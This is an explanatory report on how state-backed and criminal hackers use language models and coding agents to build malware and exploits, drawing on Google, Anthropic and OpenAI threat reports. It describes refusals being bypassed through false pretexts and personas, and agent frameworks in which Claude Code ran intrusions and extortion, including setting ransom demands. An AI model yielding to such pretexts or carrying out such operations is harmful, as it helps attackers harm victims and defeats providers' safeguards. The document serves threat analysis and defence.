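# How criminal and state hackers try to build AI agents for malware and exploit development

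## What agentic tools for malware and exploit development are

Agentic tools for malware and exploit development are programs in which a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, does part of a hacker's technical work. The model reads code, writes and runs its own, checks the result and tries again. Malware is software that spies on, damages or takes over the computer it runs on. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner did not permit. Security companies use the term "threat actors" for people or groups that carry out malicious activity on computer systems, including criminals seeking money and hackers working for a state.

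Hackers used language models well before they used agents. According to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, the Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins, state-backed groups in early 2025 mostly asked models to troubleshoot code, translate and look up targets. By the middle of that year some had built calls to a model into their malware, and in the last months of the year Mandiant saw an emerging interest in agents. On 30 October 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) that in September it had found the more advanced adversaries beginning to move from prompting to agentic workflows. On 16 November it published an issue of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

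### From a flaw to an exploit

Large programs contain mistakes, and some mistakes let an outsider do something the maker meant to forbid. Someone first has to find such a flaw and then write a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real. The proof of concept may work only one time in five, or only on the developer's own machine, so the developer tests and fixes it until it works reliably on the systems that matter. Someone can then use it against those systems.

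An exploit's value depends largely on timing. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has patched it, whether or not the maker knows about it. An n-day is a flaw that is already public and usually patched, but attackers can still use it against systems whose owners have not installed the update. The patch also helps attackers find the flaw, because it changes the faulty lines of code. *Google*, Mancini's (2026) story for The Hill, quotes GTIG's statement that attackers now run frameworks that scan software updates, work out what the maker fixed and build an attack on that flaw.

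Writing malware is closer to ordinary programming, except that defenders try to recognise and block the result. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes how espionage groups used to work. A group used its tools until defenders had built signatures, which let security software recognise known files. The group then had to spend time and money rebuilding its tools. Anthropic worries that agents can do the rebuilding and spare groups that time and expense.

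Developing and using malware and exploits involves reading program code, patches and manuals, writing code, testing it, and deciding which targets are worth the effort and when to attack. A chatbot can help with the reading and coding. Testing needs a tool that can run a program and examine the result, which an agent can do. People still make most of the decisions about targets and timing. In most of the operations that Anthropic described in September, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while humans set the targets and reviewed the results.

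Language models can look for flaws by reading code and working out what it is meant to do, which older tools hardly do. A fuzzer feeds a program large amounts of odd input and waits for a crash. A static analyser searches the code, without running it, for known dangerous patterns. Neither is much good at finding a rule that works as written but is a bad rule. For example, an office guard might check every badge except those of people carrying ladders, because someone once made an exception for the painters. A similar exception in software would cause no crash and match no known pattern, but anyone who understood the purpose of the check would see the problem. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports in the May 2026 issue of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that the best language models are getting better at spotting this sort of flaw, but still struggle with the complex permission rules in large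 companies' software.

### Agents, frameworks, personas and auditors

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal without a separate instruction for each one. The model receives the goal and outputs a request, such as to open a file. Ordinary software opens the file and adds its contents to the conversation, and the model makes its next request. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or a limit stops the loop. Anthropic (2025) describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as a tool that runs in the programmer's terminal, understands their code and takes commands in natural language.

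An agent framework is the software around one or more models that gives them tools and memory and divides up their tasks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses "scaffolding" for much the same thing. *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) describes frameworks in which a person supplies a target and an objective, and an AI planner assigns the work to other agents. Attackers do not have to write this software themselves. Anthropic says public frameworks reproduce much of the structure it first saw in a suspected state-sponsored campaign in 2025.

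The reports often mention two simpler techniques, expert personas and AI-integrated code auditing. An expert persona is an instruction telling a model to answer as a specialist, here a security specialist. AI-integrated code auditing uses software that has a language model search program code for security flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) counted both as signs of interest in agentic AI, which is a fair but generous reading. A persona is a line or two of text that anyone can type into a chatbot, and it doesn't make the model an agent. An auditing tool may be an agent, or it may be a plain program that passes files to a model one at a time and prints the answers.

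### Four degrees of use

Headlines about "AI hacking" cover very different amounts of AI. Suppose a gang wants the customer list of a furniture shop.

1. Asking a chatbot. A member of the gang has a manual for the shop's till, cannot follow one page of it and asks a chatbot to explain. Everything else the gang does by hand.
2. Having a coding agent write a tool. The gang holds a heap of stolen letters and tells an agent to write a program that sorts them by sender. The agent writes it, tries it on a few letters, mends it and hands it over. The gang did the stealing, and the gang runs the program.
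3. Having agents run parts of the operation. Overnight, agents go through everything the shop has put online and leave a ranked list of ways to approach it. In the morning the gang picks one and gives the agents their next job.
4. An operation that needs no human between start and result. The gang types the shop's name and the words "customer list" and goes to bed. By morning the list is there or it isn't, and nobody has touched a key in between.

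In the published record, hackers use AI to write tools far more often than to run operations. Guru and colleagues sorted the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 (69%) had used Claude to develop capabilities, nearly always malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network already broken into. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail to classify, so the percentages are weak evidence about hackers in general.

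The number of techniques does not show the degree of use either. Guru and colleagues gave the account behind a 2025 espionage campaign a risk score of 100 out of 100. That account used 30 techniques, while the median account used 16 and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The campaign stood out because an agent chained the techniques together and chose the next step itself.

The claim of an unattended operation is the newest and the hardest to verify. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported GTIG's finding on 16 November, along with its remark that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. But according to Mancini, GTIG says the threat has now reached a point where AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Both statements can be true if the human picks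 the target, starts the system and then does not intervene. An investigator would need a nearly complete log to show that nobody intervened. Highly automated attacks also don't necessarily use new methods. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told the press that these attacks use no "groundbreaking methods" and target unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale.

### Malware that calls a model while it runs

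In all four degrees, the threat actor uses the model, but some malware also contacts a language model itself from the victim's machine and acts on the reply. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) distinguishes malware that changes its behaviour mid-run from the use of AI as a productivity aid. Mandiant describes two early cases. PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian state group used against Ukraine, used a model to generate short commands for stealing documents, and was the first such malware that GTIG saw in live operations. PROMPTFLUX, which was experimental, prompted a model to rewrite its code every hour.

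Malware that sends a model one prompt and carries out the response is not an agent, because it has no loop. PROMPTSPY, an Android program in GTIG's May report, is closer to an agent. It sends the model a description of the phone's screen and carries out the taps and swipes the model returns.

The two uses leave different evidence. Malware that calls a model needs a prompt and some way to reach the model, so an analyst with a copy can look for these, and the AI company can close the account it uses. A program that was written by a coding agent but runs without calling a model may carry no sign of where it came from.

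### Dual use

Nearly everything described above has a lawful counterpart. Penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, want the same personas, auditors and frameworks. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) mentions that the company's own testers are bringing AI into their mock attacks. Google runs an agent called Big Sleep to find flaws and another tool, CodeMender, to repair them. Threat actors have also used penetration-testing frameworks against real victims, which is why Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote its October guidance.

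A single request therefore rarely reveals its purpose. Both a maintainer and an attacker might write "Check this code for flaws." Sometimes the same person looks for flaws for both legitimate and criminal reasons. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws to a company) from two of the firms they had broken into. Even a prompt taken from working malware can look innocent, as Google Threat Intelligence Group said of one it found in 2025.

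This complicates safeguards, which are an AI provider's defences against misuse: trained refusals, classifiers that screen use, and account closures. Blocking every request that could help an attacker would also block defenders. Anthropic sends the riskier dual-use work through a verification programme for security professionals. Guru and colleagues also changed how risk is calculated. The traditional formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. Their score adds the actor's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, so a curious beginner who accidentally makes a dangerous exploit, with no ill intent, still counts as a risk. They acknowledge that, as a result, the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

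### What the names of groups mean

Intent is easier to judge from who is asking, and the reports identify these actors by codes. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", and a number after it (APT31, APT41) identifies a group that analysts consider coherent and state-backed. UNC, for "uncategorized", refers to related activity that Google's analysts have not yet tied to a known group. GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", is Anthropic's internal label for actors it has seen abusing AI.

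Each security company has its own names for hacker groups. Axios' *Cyber firms explain their ongoing hacker group name game* (2022) noted that the Russian group Google called APT29 was Cozy Bear and Nobelium to others. On 24 July 2026, Google introduced new names, which add to the confusion for now but may eventually reduce it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) replaces the numbers with two words, and the second word gives the group's origin or type. CASTLE stands for China and RELIC for Russia, so APT31 is now TIDE CASTLE and APT29 is ICE RELIC. Google still uses UNC for early-stage clusters. Most of the evidence predates the change and uses the old numbers.

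Analysts identify hackers through a series of inferences, which *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023) divides into three tiers. They first cluster traces that belong together, such as internet addresses and domains. They then use the cluster to build a profile of the hackers' skills and motives. The last tier is an identity, which analysts often never establish and which may be no more than the sponsor. This process can take a long time. Mandiant published on the hackers behind the 2020 SolarWinds break-in as UNC2452, and merged that cluster into APT29 many months later.

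So "linked to China" means that analysts connect the activity with other activity they attribute to Chinese interests. It doesn't mean that they know who carried it out or that a ministry ordered it. Analysts can also be confident in a broad attribution but not in a more specific one. Collier and Ronis give the example of analysts who are sure that a Russian state sponsor was behind an operation but unsure which Russian group carried it out. Google labels its links to named groups "confirmed" when it has full confidence, "suspected" when its confidence is moderate or high, and "possible association" when it is low, according to Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution*.

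Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the operation without qualification to "a Chinese state-sponsored group", but in September 2026 Anthropic described the same campaign as "suspected state-sponsored". There are reasons to be cautious about attribution. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) found that 64% of the hacker groups it examined had no distinctive habits by which analysts could recognise them, even with data added from further threat reports. AI may make attribution harder still, because a lone operator with a good framework can now work on a scale that once suggested a state.

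### Six kinds of evidence

When Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) announced the new names, it warned that no two organisations have exactly the same view of the threats. A single report can also combine several views. GTIG's May report draws on Mandiant's investigations, Gemini and the group's own research, and a claim based on one of these sources may be no guide to what the others would show. Interpreting a claim therefore requires knowing whose observations it rests on and what they could see.

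- AI companies' usage records. The company can see what an account asked its model and what the model returned. It cannot see the same person's work with a rival's model, and it often loses sight of a tool once the code leaves the conversation.
- Logs left on attackers' machines. Researchers who find a careless attacker's server can read prompts, notes and results together, sometimes from several models. Careful attackers leave no such server open.
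- Intrusion investigations. Mandiant alone spent more than 500,000 hours on these in 2025. Investigators see what reached the victim's systems, and usually have to infer what produced it.
- Tool and forum monitoring. Anyone who watches the markets can see what sellers advertise and what developers publish. Whether a buyer ever got it to work is another matter.
- Analysis of finished code. The analyst has the product itself and can look for marks of a model's style, but cannot tell from these how much a human contributed.
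- Controlled tests. Here the researchers see every step, failures included, on targets they chose and with no criminal in the room.

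## Expert personas and code auditing in Google's records of Gemini use

Since January 2025, Google has published reports on what hackers ask Gemini. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) counted the use of an expert persona as a sign of interest in agents. That persona came from APT31, and the code auditor came from UNC795. Both groups are Chinese. How much the two cases prove depends on what Google could see and how it identified the people using the accounts.

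### How Google links an account to a group

Hacking groups such as APT31 don't identify themselves when they sign up for Gemini, so Google has to link accounts to them by other means. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) already tracks government-backed groups and the infrastructure they attack from. According to its *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), it then looks for the same technical signals in activity on Google's own platforms. For example, if a group has been sending phishing emails through a certain server and somebody opens Gemini from that server, GTIG has a reason to look at the account. Analysts then review the prompts, partly with the help of a language model. GTIG does not publish the signals behind a particular match, so outsiders cannot verify them.

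What users type into Gemini can strengthen the link between their use of it and a hacking campaign. In 2025 an Iranian group that Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) calls TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that still contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. GTIG used the mistake to disrupt the group's wider campaign. Another actor, UNC6418, used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and shortly afterwards GTIG saw it target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign. The link was weaker for TEMP.Hex, a Chinese group that researched particular people in Pakistan and then included similar targets there in a campaign.

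This method is more likely to find groups that GTIG already tracks and that don't carefully separate their AI accounts from their attacks. A new group, or a known one using equipment not linked to its past attacks, can look like any other customer. GTIG's certainty also varies by case. In February 2026 it attributed activity to APT31 and UNC795 without qualification, but described other activity as only "likely associated" with APT41.

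When Google identifies a hacker's account, it disables the account and then sees little of what the hacker does next. Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, uses the hackers' attempts to make the model and its classifiers better at refusing such requests.

### What hackers did with Gemini in 2024

The January 2025 report from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) is now dated. It covered only the Gemini web chat application, and a Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place during 2024, when coding agents were still rare. GTIG found state-backed groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini. China backed more than 20 of the groups, Iran over ten, North Korea nine and Russia three. The Iranian groups used Gemini most, and APT42, which specialises in phishing, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian groups' use.

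Most of the requests were ordinary. GTIG compared the Chinese groups to an IT administrator trying to save time on routine jobs, although the same help is more useful to an intruder in another organisation's network. One Russian group asked Gemini to rewrite public malware in another programming language. A North Korean group asked for code to record from a webcam and kept asking after it received several versions, which GTIG read as possible frustration with the answers. A Chinese group tried unsuccessfully to get help to reverse engineer a security product.

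The groups researched only software flaws that were already public. APT42, for example, asked for a list of the critical flaws from 2023. It also asked for help preparing a training course on how attack teams can use AI tools, so at least one group was thinking about using these tools in attacks before it had achieved much with them.

Some hackers also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. They copied these from the internet and added a line with their own request. According to GTIG, none of the jailbreaks worked, and one group gave up after a refusal. GTIG concluded that AI was making hackers more productive but not giving them novel capabilities, and that it was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". For skilled hackers, it compared Gemini to the attack toolkits they already had.

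### Coding help in 2025

GTIG published its next report on the subject in November 2025. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, presented it as showing a shift from using AI solely for productivity to using malware that calls a model while it runs. Hackers' requests to Gemini for help building tools had changed much less.

In August 2025, APT41, a Chinese group, asked Gemini for help with C++ and Go code for several tools, including one for controlling infected machines. It also asked about disguising code to make it harder for analysts to read. UNC4899, a North Korean group, used Gemini to write code, improve its tools and research exploits. From the topics, GTIG inferred that the group was preparing to attack web browsers and edge devices, such as firewalls, which sit between a company's network and the internet. GTIG put this case under a heading about attempts to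 develop novel capabilities, but it describes only research and coding help and reports no novel result.

A suspected Chinese actor's use of Gemini is easier to count as extending the range of systems it could work on. The actor was already familiar with Windows and used Gemini for help with systems it did not know, including cloud services and the software that companies use to run programs across many servers. GTIG still grouped this with the productivity gains it had found in January. That seems right if productivity is understood broadly, since being able to work on an unfamiliar kind of system does more for a hacker than save time.

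The first of these tool-building cases to use the word "agent" involves APT42, a government-backed group that tried to build what GTIG calls a "Data Processing Agent". The tool would turn a user's question, asked in ordinary language, into a database query. APT42 gave Gemini the layouts of several kinds of personal records and wanted to find the owner of a phone number, follow someone's travel or list people with something in common. The tool was not meant for making malware or exploits. It may not have been an agent either, because turning one question into one query takes a single step, and GTIG does not describe a loop.

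### APT31 and UNC795

Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 report, which covers the last three months of 2025, describes APT31's approach as highly structured. APT31 prompted Gemini with an expert security persona and a made-up scenario, and used it to automate vulnerability analysis and write testing plans for specific targets in the United States. The material included ways to bypass the filters that protect websites. It also included results from tests for a common database flaw, which suggests that somebody had already begun to probe the targets.

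Penetration testers normally write a testing plan before a job to set out what to try and in what order. GTIG remarks that APT31's activity blurred the line between a routine security assessment and malicious reconnaissance. GTIG does not report whether APT31 carried out its plans or got into any of the targets.

It is also unclear how much of the work was automated. "Automate" could equally mean that Gemini ran security tools through a framework and read their output, or that a person pasted test results into a chat in a fixed format and saved a few hours of reading. The best clue is that one prompt mentioned HexStrike, a public framework that connects models to security tools. But the user mentioned it while claiming to be a security researcher trying it out, a scenario GTIG considers fabricated. APT31 may have been trying HexStrike and lying about why, or it may have made up the trial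 as well.

UNC795 used Gemini more heavily, returning several days a week to troubleshoot code, do research and produce technical capabilities for its break-ins. GTIG found that the group relied on Gemini at every stage of its attacks. Its requests triggered Google's safety systems, and Gemini did not comply with its attempts to create things that Google's policies forbid. The group presumably kept returning because Gemini was useful to it, so the refusals probably stopped the worst requests but still left it with a good deal of help.

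UNC795 used Gemini to create what GTIG calls an AI-integrated code auditing capability, and this is the part of the case that GTIG connects with agents. GTIG is slightly inconsistent about how far the work got. In its overview, it writes that hackers were "attempting to create" such a capability, but in its account of UNC795 it says the group used Gemini "to create" one. GTIG doesn't say in either passage whose code the auditor was meant to check, how it worked or whether it ever found a flaw.

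GTIG doesn't say which of UNC795's requests Gemini refused. Gemini may well have helped with the code auditor, since many software companies would ask for the same kind of tool, and refused other requests.

The same report describes two groups whose use of Gemini stayed closer to the old pattern. The activity linked to APT41 consisted of troubleshooting, translating code between languages and learning about tools. Several times, someone pasted in the introductory page of an open-source tool and asked what it was for and how to use it. APT42 was developing new malware and used Gemini for debugging, code and research into exploitation techniques. Both groups wanted answers to use themselves, whereas UNC795 wanted a program that would keep putting questions to a model after the conversation was over. This difference is the best reason to read the auditor as a step towards agents, even if the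 program turned out to be simple.

### "Beginning to show interest"

GTIG said threat actors were "beginning to show interest in building agentic AI capabilities" to support their work on malware and other tools, which does not mean they had built any. It cited the persona and the auditor as examples of this interest, and qualified its statement about UNC795 with "likely."

Shortly afterwards, GTIG mentions a tool advertised as able to create and maintain autonomous agents. In the same sentence, it says it has "not yet seen evidence of these capabilities being used in the wild", meaning in real operations. "These capabilities" could refer to the tool's advertised abilities. The phrase could also refer to the previous sentence, where GTIG says hackers want agents for automated phishing aimed at particular people, sophisticated malware and disruptive campaigns.

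The narrow reading is that GTIG had not caught anyone using what the advertisement offered, which has little to do with APT31 or UNC795. The broad reading is that GTIG had not seen hackers use agents in any real operation by February 2026. Anthropic had already described a Chinese group doing that with Claude in 2025, so the broad reading makes sense only if GTIG was referring strictly to its own observations. The narrow reading fits the grammar slightly better. Under either reading, GTIG did not claim that APT31 or UNC795 had a working agent.

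Six days later, Hultquist (2026) used stronger wording in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a Google newsletter for security executives, writing that threat actors "have begun to develop" agentic capabilities and giving the same two examples. Hultquist also wrote that APT31 was using agentic capabilities to automate its reconnaissance and work on a larger scale, though the newsletter still called this experimentation. The full report supports the claim that APT31 automated some of its reconnaissance, but it gives much less support to the word "agentic", for the reasons above. The newsletter adds no evidence, so February's more cautious phrase fits the cases better.

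### Auditors, bulk prompts and old bug reports

By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) had reported that groups linked to China and North Korea were particularly interested in using AI for vulnerability research, and had described three distinct approaches.

UNC2814 relied on personas, telling Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or as an expert in the security of compiled C and C++ programs. It asked about embedded devices, the small computers inside things like routers. Its interests included the built-in software of TP-Link routers and programs for a protocol that companies use to exchange files. In GTIG's published example, the user wanted flaws that would let an outsider run code on a device without logging in. This is more focused than asking for a list of last year's critical flaws, because the group was looking for flaws in a particular device's software. GTIG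 does not report that the group found any.

GTIG saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts that analysed known flaws one after another and checked proof-of-concept exploits for them. The flaws already had catalogue numbers, so APT45 was working on n-days rather than discovering new flaws. The benefit is saved labour. If a person needed ten minutes for each check, 3,000 checks would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. GTIG concluded that the prompts gave APT45 a more robust collection of exploits than it could practically manage without AI.

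That conclusion goes further than the published details. GTIG does not say how many exploits worked or how APT45 checked them. A model can read an exploit and give an opinion on whether it should work, but confirming that requires running it against a vulnerable system. GTIG also does not say whether a person, a simple script or an agent sent the prompts. It calls the prompts both "repetitive" and "recursive" in their analysis. A script working through a list would produce repetition, but recursion suggests that some answers fed into later questions. If the model's answers determined what came next, APT45 had something close to an agent.

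GTIG reports that other hackers, in groups it does not name, were trying out agent tools alongside intentionally vulnerable practice systems. It took this as a sign that they wanted to make AI-generated attack code more reliable before using it on anyone. An agent with a practice system can run an exploit, check whether it works and revise it if it fails. This testing and revision is the slow part of turning a proof of concept into a dependable exploit.

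The third approach was to give a model examples of past vulnerabilities. Unnamed threat actors experimented with a public collection drawn from more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases, which the Chinese bug-bounty platform WooYun had gathered between 2010 and 2016. The collection's makers had condensed the cases into an add-on for Claude Code. Such an add-on gives the model selected knowledge along with the code it is examining, and the model picks up the pattern without retraining, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, an old case might describe a shop whose website accepted any price the customer's browser sent back. A model that has just processed that case is more likely to check the next shop's code for the same flaw.

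GTIG says the collection leads a model to approach code as a seasoned expert would and to notice logic flaws it might otherwise miss. This is plausible because programmers still trust things they shouldn't, even though the newest case is about ten years old and much of the software in the cases must have gone out of use. However, GTIG does not compare a model's performance with and without the collection, or mention any flaw that hackers found with its help.

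### What a persona is for

Telling a model to answer as a security auditor could help a hacker in two ways. It might make a suspicious request look like professional work, so that the model grants something it would otherwise refuse. Or it might make the answers more technical and more likely to identify flaws. Ordinary users hope for this second effect when they tell a model to act as a lawyer or a chef.

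GTIG leans towards seeing the personas as a pretext. In May it described UNC2814's prompts as "persona-driven jailbreaking", and in an appendix it classed expert personas as a way of getting models past their safeguards. Good evidence that a persona did this would be a model refusing a request without the persona and granting the same request with it. GTIG has published no such comparison for APT31 or UNC2814.

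In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that a China-linked actor had asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a system the actor had already compromised. Gemini refused. The actor then gave a false, harmless-sounding reason and received information that it could have misused to exploit the system. It seems to have learnt from this, because it began many later requests about phishing and exploitation with the same excuse. GTIG adds that the prompts would have been harmless if the excuse had been true, which makes such cases hard to screen out. TEMP.Zagros also made up reasons after refusals and posed as a student, but GTIG doesn't report how well this worked.

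These are good evidence that hackers use pretexts and that one of them worked. But a pretext is a lie about the user, while an expert persona is a role for the model, and GTIG's published examples include both. In the line it printed from APT31, the user claims to be a researcher and the model has no role. The prompt from UNC2814 gives the model a role and also has the user explain what they are working on. A hacker who really is examining a router can give such an explanation without lying, except by leaving out what the results are for.

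The WooYun collection of 85,000 bug reports is the clearest case of steering. Anyone who loads it into a coding tool wants the tool to get better at finding flaws, whether or not it does, because sounding respectable doesn't require so many reports.

The published record supports the view that the false stories about users served as a pretext and the case collection served to steer the model, but it doesn't show which purpose the expert persona served. GTIG's analysts could see far more of these conversations than they published, and the unpublished exchanges may settle the question. A hacker might also have wanted both effects, or have copied the habit from a prompt-writing guide without much thought. Controlled tests are needed to show whether personas improve a model's answers at all.

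### The rest of what hackers do

Google can report in this detail only on its own models, and hackers also use others, so low use of Gemini may not mean low use of AI. GTIG found only three Russian groups using Gemini in 2024, mostly for harmless requests, and could not tell why there was so little use. The groups might have been avoiding Western companies that could watch them, using Russian products, running models on their own machines, or favoring another Western model.

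The cases from 2026 raise the same difficulty. GTIG doesn't name the model that APT45 sent thousands of prompts to, and the WooYun add-on was made for another company's coding tool. GTIG believes criminals developed a zero-day exploit with AI, but it does not think they used Gemini. Some groups deliberately spread their work across providers. UNC5673, a Chinese cluster, used software that pools accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models behind a single relay, so any one of those companies would see only a fraction of the group's prompts.

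GTIG's reports also don't state how many accounts or prompts it examined, though they count groups and sometimes give a share, such as APT42's 30% of Iranian use. UNC795's auditor might be the only project of its kind or one of many. Readers also can't work out from these reports what proportion of hackers have moved from asking questions to building tools. In September 2026 Hultquist said that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. That is probably a safe assumption, but "some capacity" could include a group that only uses AI to translate its emails.

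GTIG's September report supports this. According to SecurityWeek's summary, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), APT42 was using AI, including Gemini, to find email addresses, research its targets and translate, much as it did in 2024. APT24, a Chinese group, used Gemini for tasks ranging from gathering intelligence to developing attack capabilities. An unnamed Chinese group was experimenting with AI development tools to build an automated pipeline that would exploit systems and then keep working inside them. This project is more ambitious than UNC795's auditor, but the word "experimenting" leaves it unclear whether the pipeline ever ran.

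By 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) was writing that threat actors increasingly go beyond basic prompting and deploy autonomous multi-agent frameworks. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reported that both state-backed and criminal groups were adopting them. In nine months, GTIG's wording had gone from "beginning to show interest" to "deploying". Much of that shift surely reflects a change in what hackers do, but some of it may come from GTIG looking in more places. The January 2025 report drew on one chat application, the May 2026 report added Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, and the November report also covers tools from outside Google.

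The biggest gap in Google's records is whether the tools worked. GTIG could follow UNC6418's work from a search in Gemini to a phishing campaign against the same accounts, but in February and May 2026 it published nothing connecting APT31's testing plans, UNC795's auditor, UNC2814's router research or APT45's exploits to any particular break-in. The projects may have come to nothing, Google may have closed the accounts in time, or the groups may have succeeded without Google noticing. The conversation in which Gemini helped UNC795 write its auditor could look much the same whether the auditor later found a dozen flaws or none. Google would learn the difference only if the group came back with the results, or if an investigator came across the flaws in somebody's network.

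## Coding agents misused by hackers: the reports of Anthropic and OpenAI

Google could read APT31's testing plans but could not see the results. A coding agent gives its developer a fuller record because it runs commands itself and the results come back into the conversation. If a hacker has Claude Code try a stolen password, Anthropic can see whether the reply was a login or an error. Anthropic can therefore trace hackers' operations further in its reports than Google does in its reports on Gemini. But Anthropic's reports cover only what passes through Claude, and part of the record is Claude's own description of events, which is not always accurate.

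### Extortion and ransomware in 2025

In the summer of 2025 a criminal, whom Anthropic labels GTG-2002, used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and blackmail them with it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the attacks "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude searched for ways in, copied and sorted the data, and used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

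It is unclear how much of this the criminal decided. In August, Anthropic wrote that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as how to get into a network and which data to take. In November, when it had a more automated case to compare, Anthropic wrote that humans were "very much still in the loop" in these earlier operations. Both can be true, since a person can direct an agent that makes many choices itself. But how autonomous an operation sounds depends on what the writer compares it with.

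The second case involves ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. From at least January 2025, someone in Britain whom Anthropic calls GTG-5004 sold ransomware kits on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The seller appeared unable to write the encryption or fix faults without Claude, yet the product was capable and became more sophisticated over the months. A user's questions are fairly good evidence of what the user doesn't know, although people also ask about things they could do themselves. Anthropic gives no figures for buyers or victims.

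A Russian-speaking developer in the same report knew Windows well but relied on Claude to write malware. Copies of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, within two hours of Claude producing it. The uploads came from Russia, Ukraine and the UK, which Anthropic took as a sign that the developer might already be using it. Some could equally have been the developer's own tests. Even so, this is one of the few cases in which an AI company could trace code after it left the conversation.

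### OpenAI's malware cases

OpenAI's cases from the same year are less dramatic. *Cyber threat actors* (2025) covers accounts, possibly linked to North Korea, used to research hacking tools and malware. *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian speaker who used ChatGPT to debug and refine Windows malware and set up the servers that controlled it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) added three more cases. In one, a Russian-speaking operator used ChatGPT to work on a remote-access trojan, which gives an outsider control of a computer, and on programs that steal passwords. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malware, but the operator still got code for components that also have lawful uses. This was probably a real development project, because the operator kept returning to the same code across conversations.

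The second case involved Korean-language accounts, each used for one kind of job, such as setting up private networks on Windows servers. Their activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in that campaign. The third case involved a group that wrote in Chinese and used ChatGPT for phishing emails and for debugging its tools. OpenAI judged the group's developers competent but unsophisticated. For example, they discussed the finer points of encryption but then used a simple fixed key. Some of their code resembled malware that the security company Volexity found in real attacks. The group also looked into automating more of its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI could not tell whether it went ahead.

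In all three cases, OpenAI saw the hackers do routine work faster but saw no new capability. They were adding AI to their existing methods, and none of them had OpenAI's models run their tools. OpenAI could not verify what they did with the code.

OpenAI and Anthropic asked different questions, which is why this seems to contradict Anthropic's account of the ransomware seller. OpenAI asked whether its models gave hackers anything they could not have obtained from public sources. By that standard the seller, GTG-5004, may have gained nothing, because the methods Anthropic lists in the ransomware were already known. Anthropic asked what the seller could have done without Claude, and concluded that it was very little. Estimating how many people can now make ransomware requires Anthropic's answer, while OpenAI's is more useful for judging whether existing defences still detect the methods.

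OpenAI's more recent threat reports add little to this comparison. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, are about scams and covert propaganda. The June report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), is about propaganda too, as are the October cases that Antoniuk (2026) describes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI's best-documented malware cases therefore date from 2025, before most of the developments in agents that Google and Anthropic have reported. Malware developers may still be using ChatGPT, though. OpenAI writes in its cybersecurity action plan that malicious actors are using AI to speed up malware development and that they don't need the most advanced models to do real harm.

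### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation, which it labelled GTG-1002, and spent the next ten days working out its extent. The operators had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

The operators had built a framework around Claude Code. They typed in a target, and the framework set groups of Claude Code instances to work on it, often on several targets at once. Some instances, the orchestrators, divided the operation into small tasks, and others carried them out. They mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords, and searched the stolen data for anything of intelligence value. They also kept notes, so that work could resume days later without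 a person having to reconstruct the earlier progress. The operators had falsely presented the work to Claude as defensive security testing.

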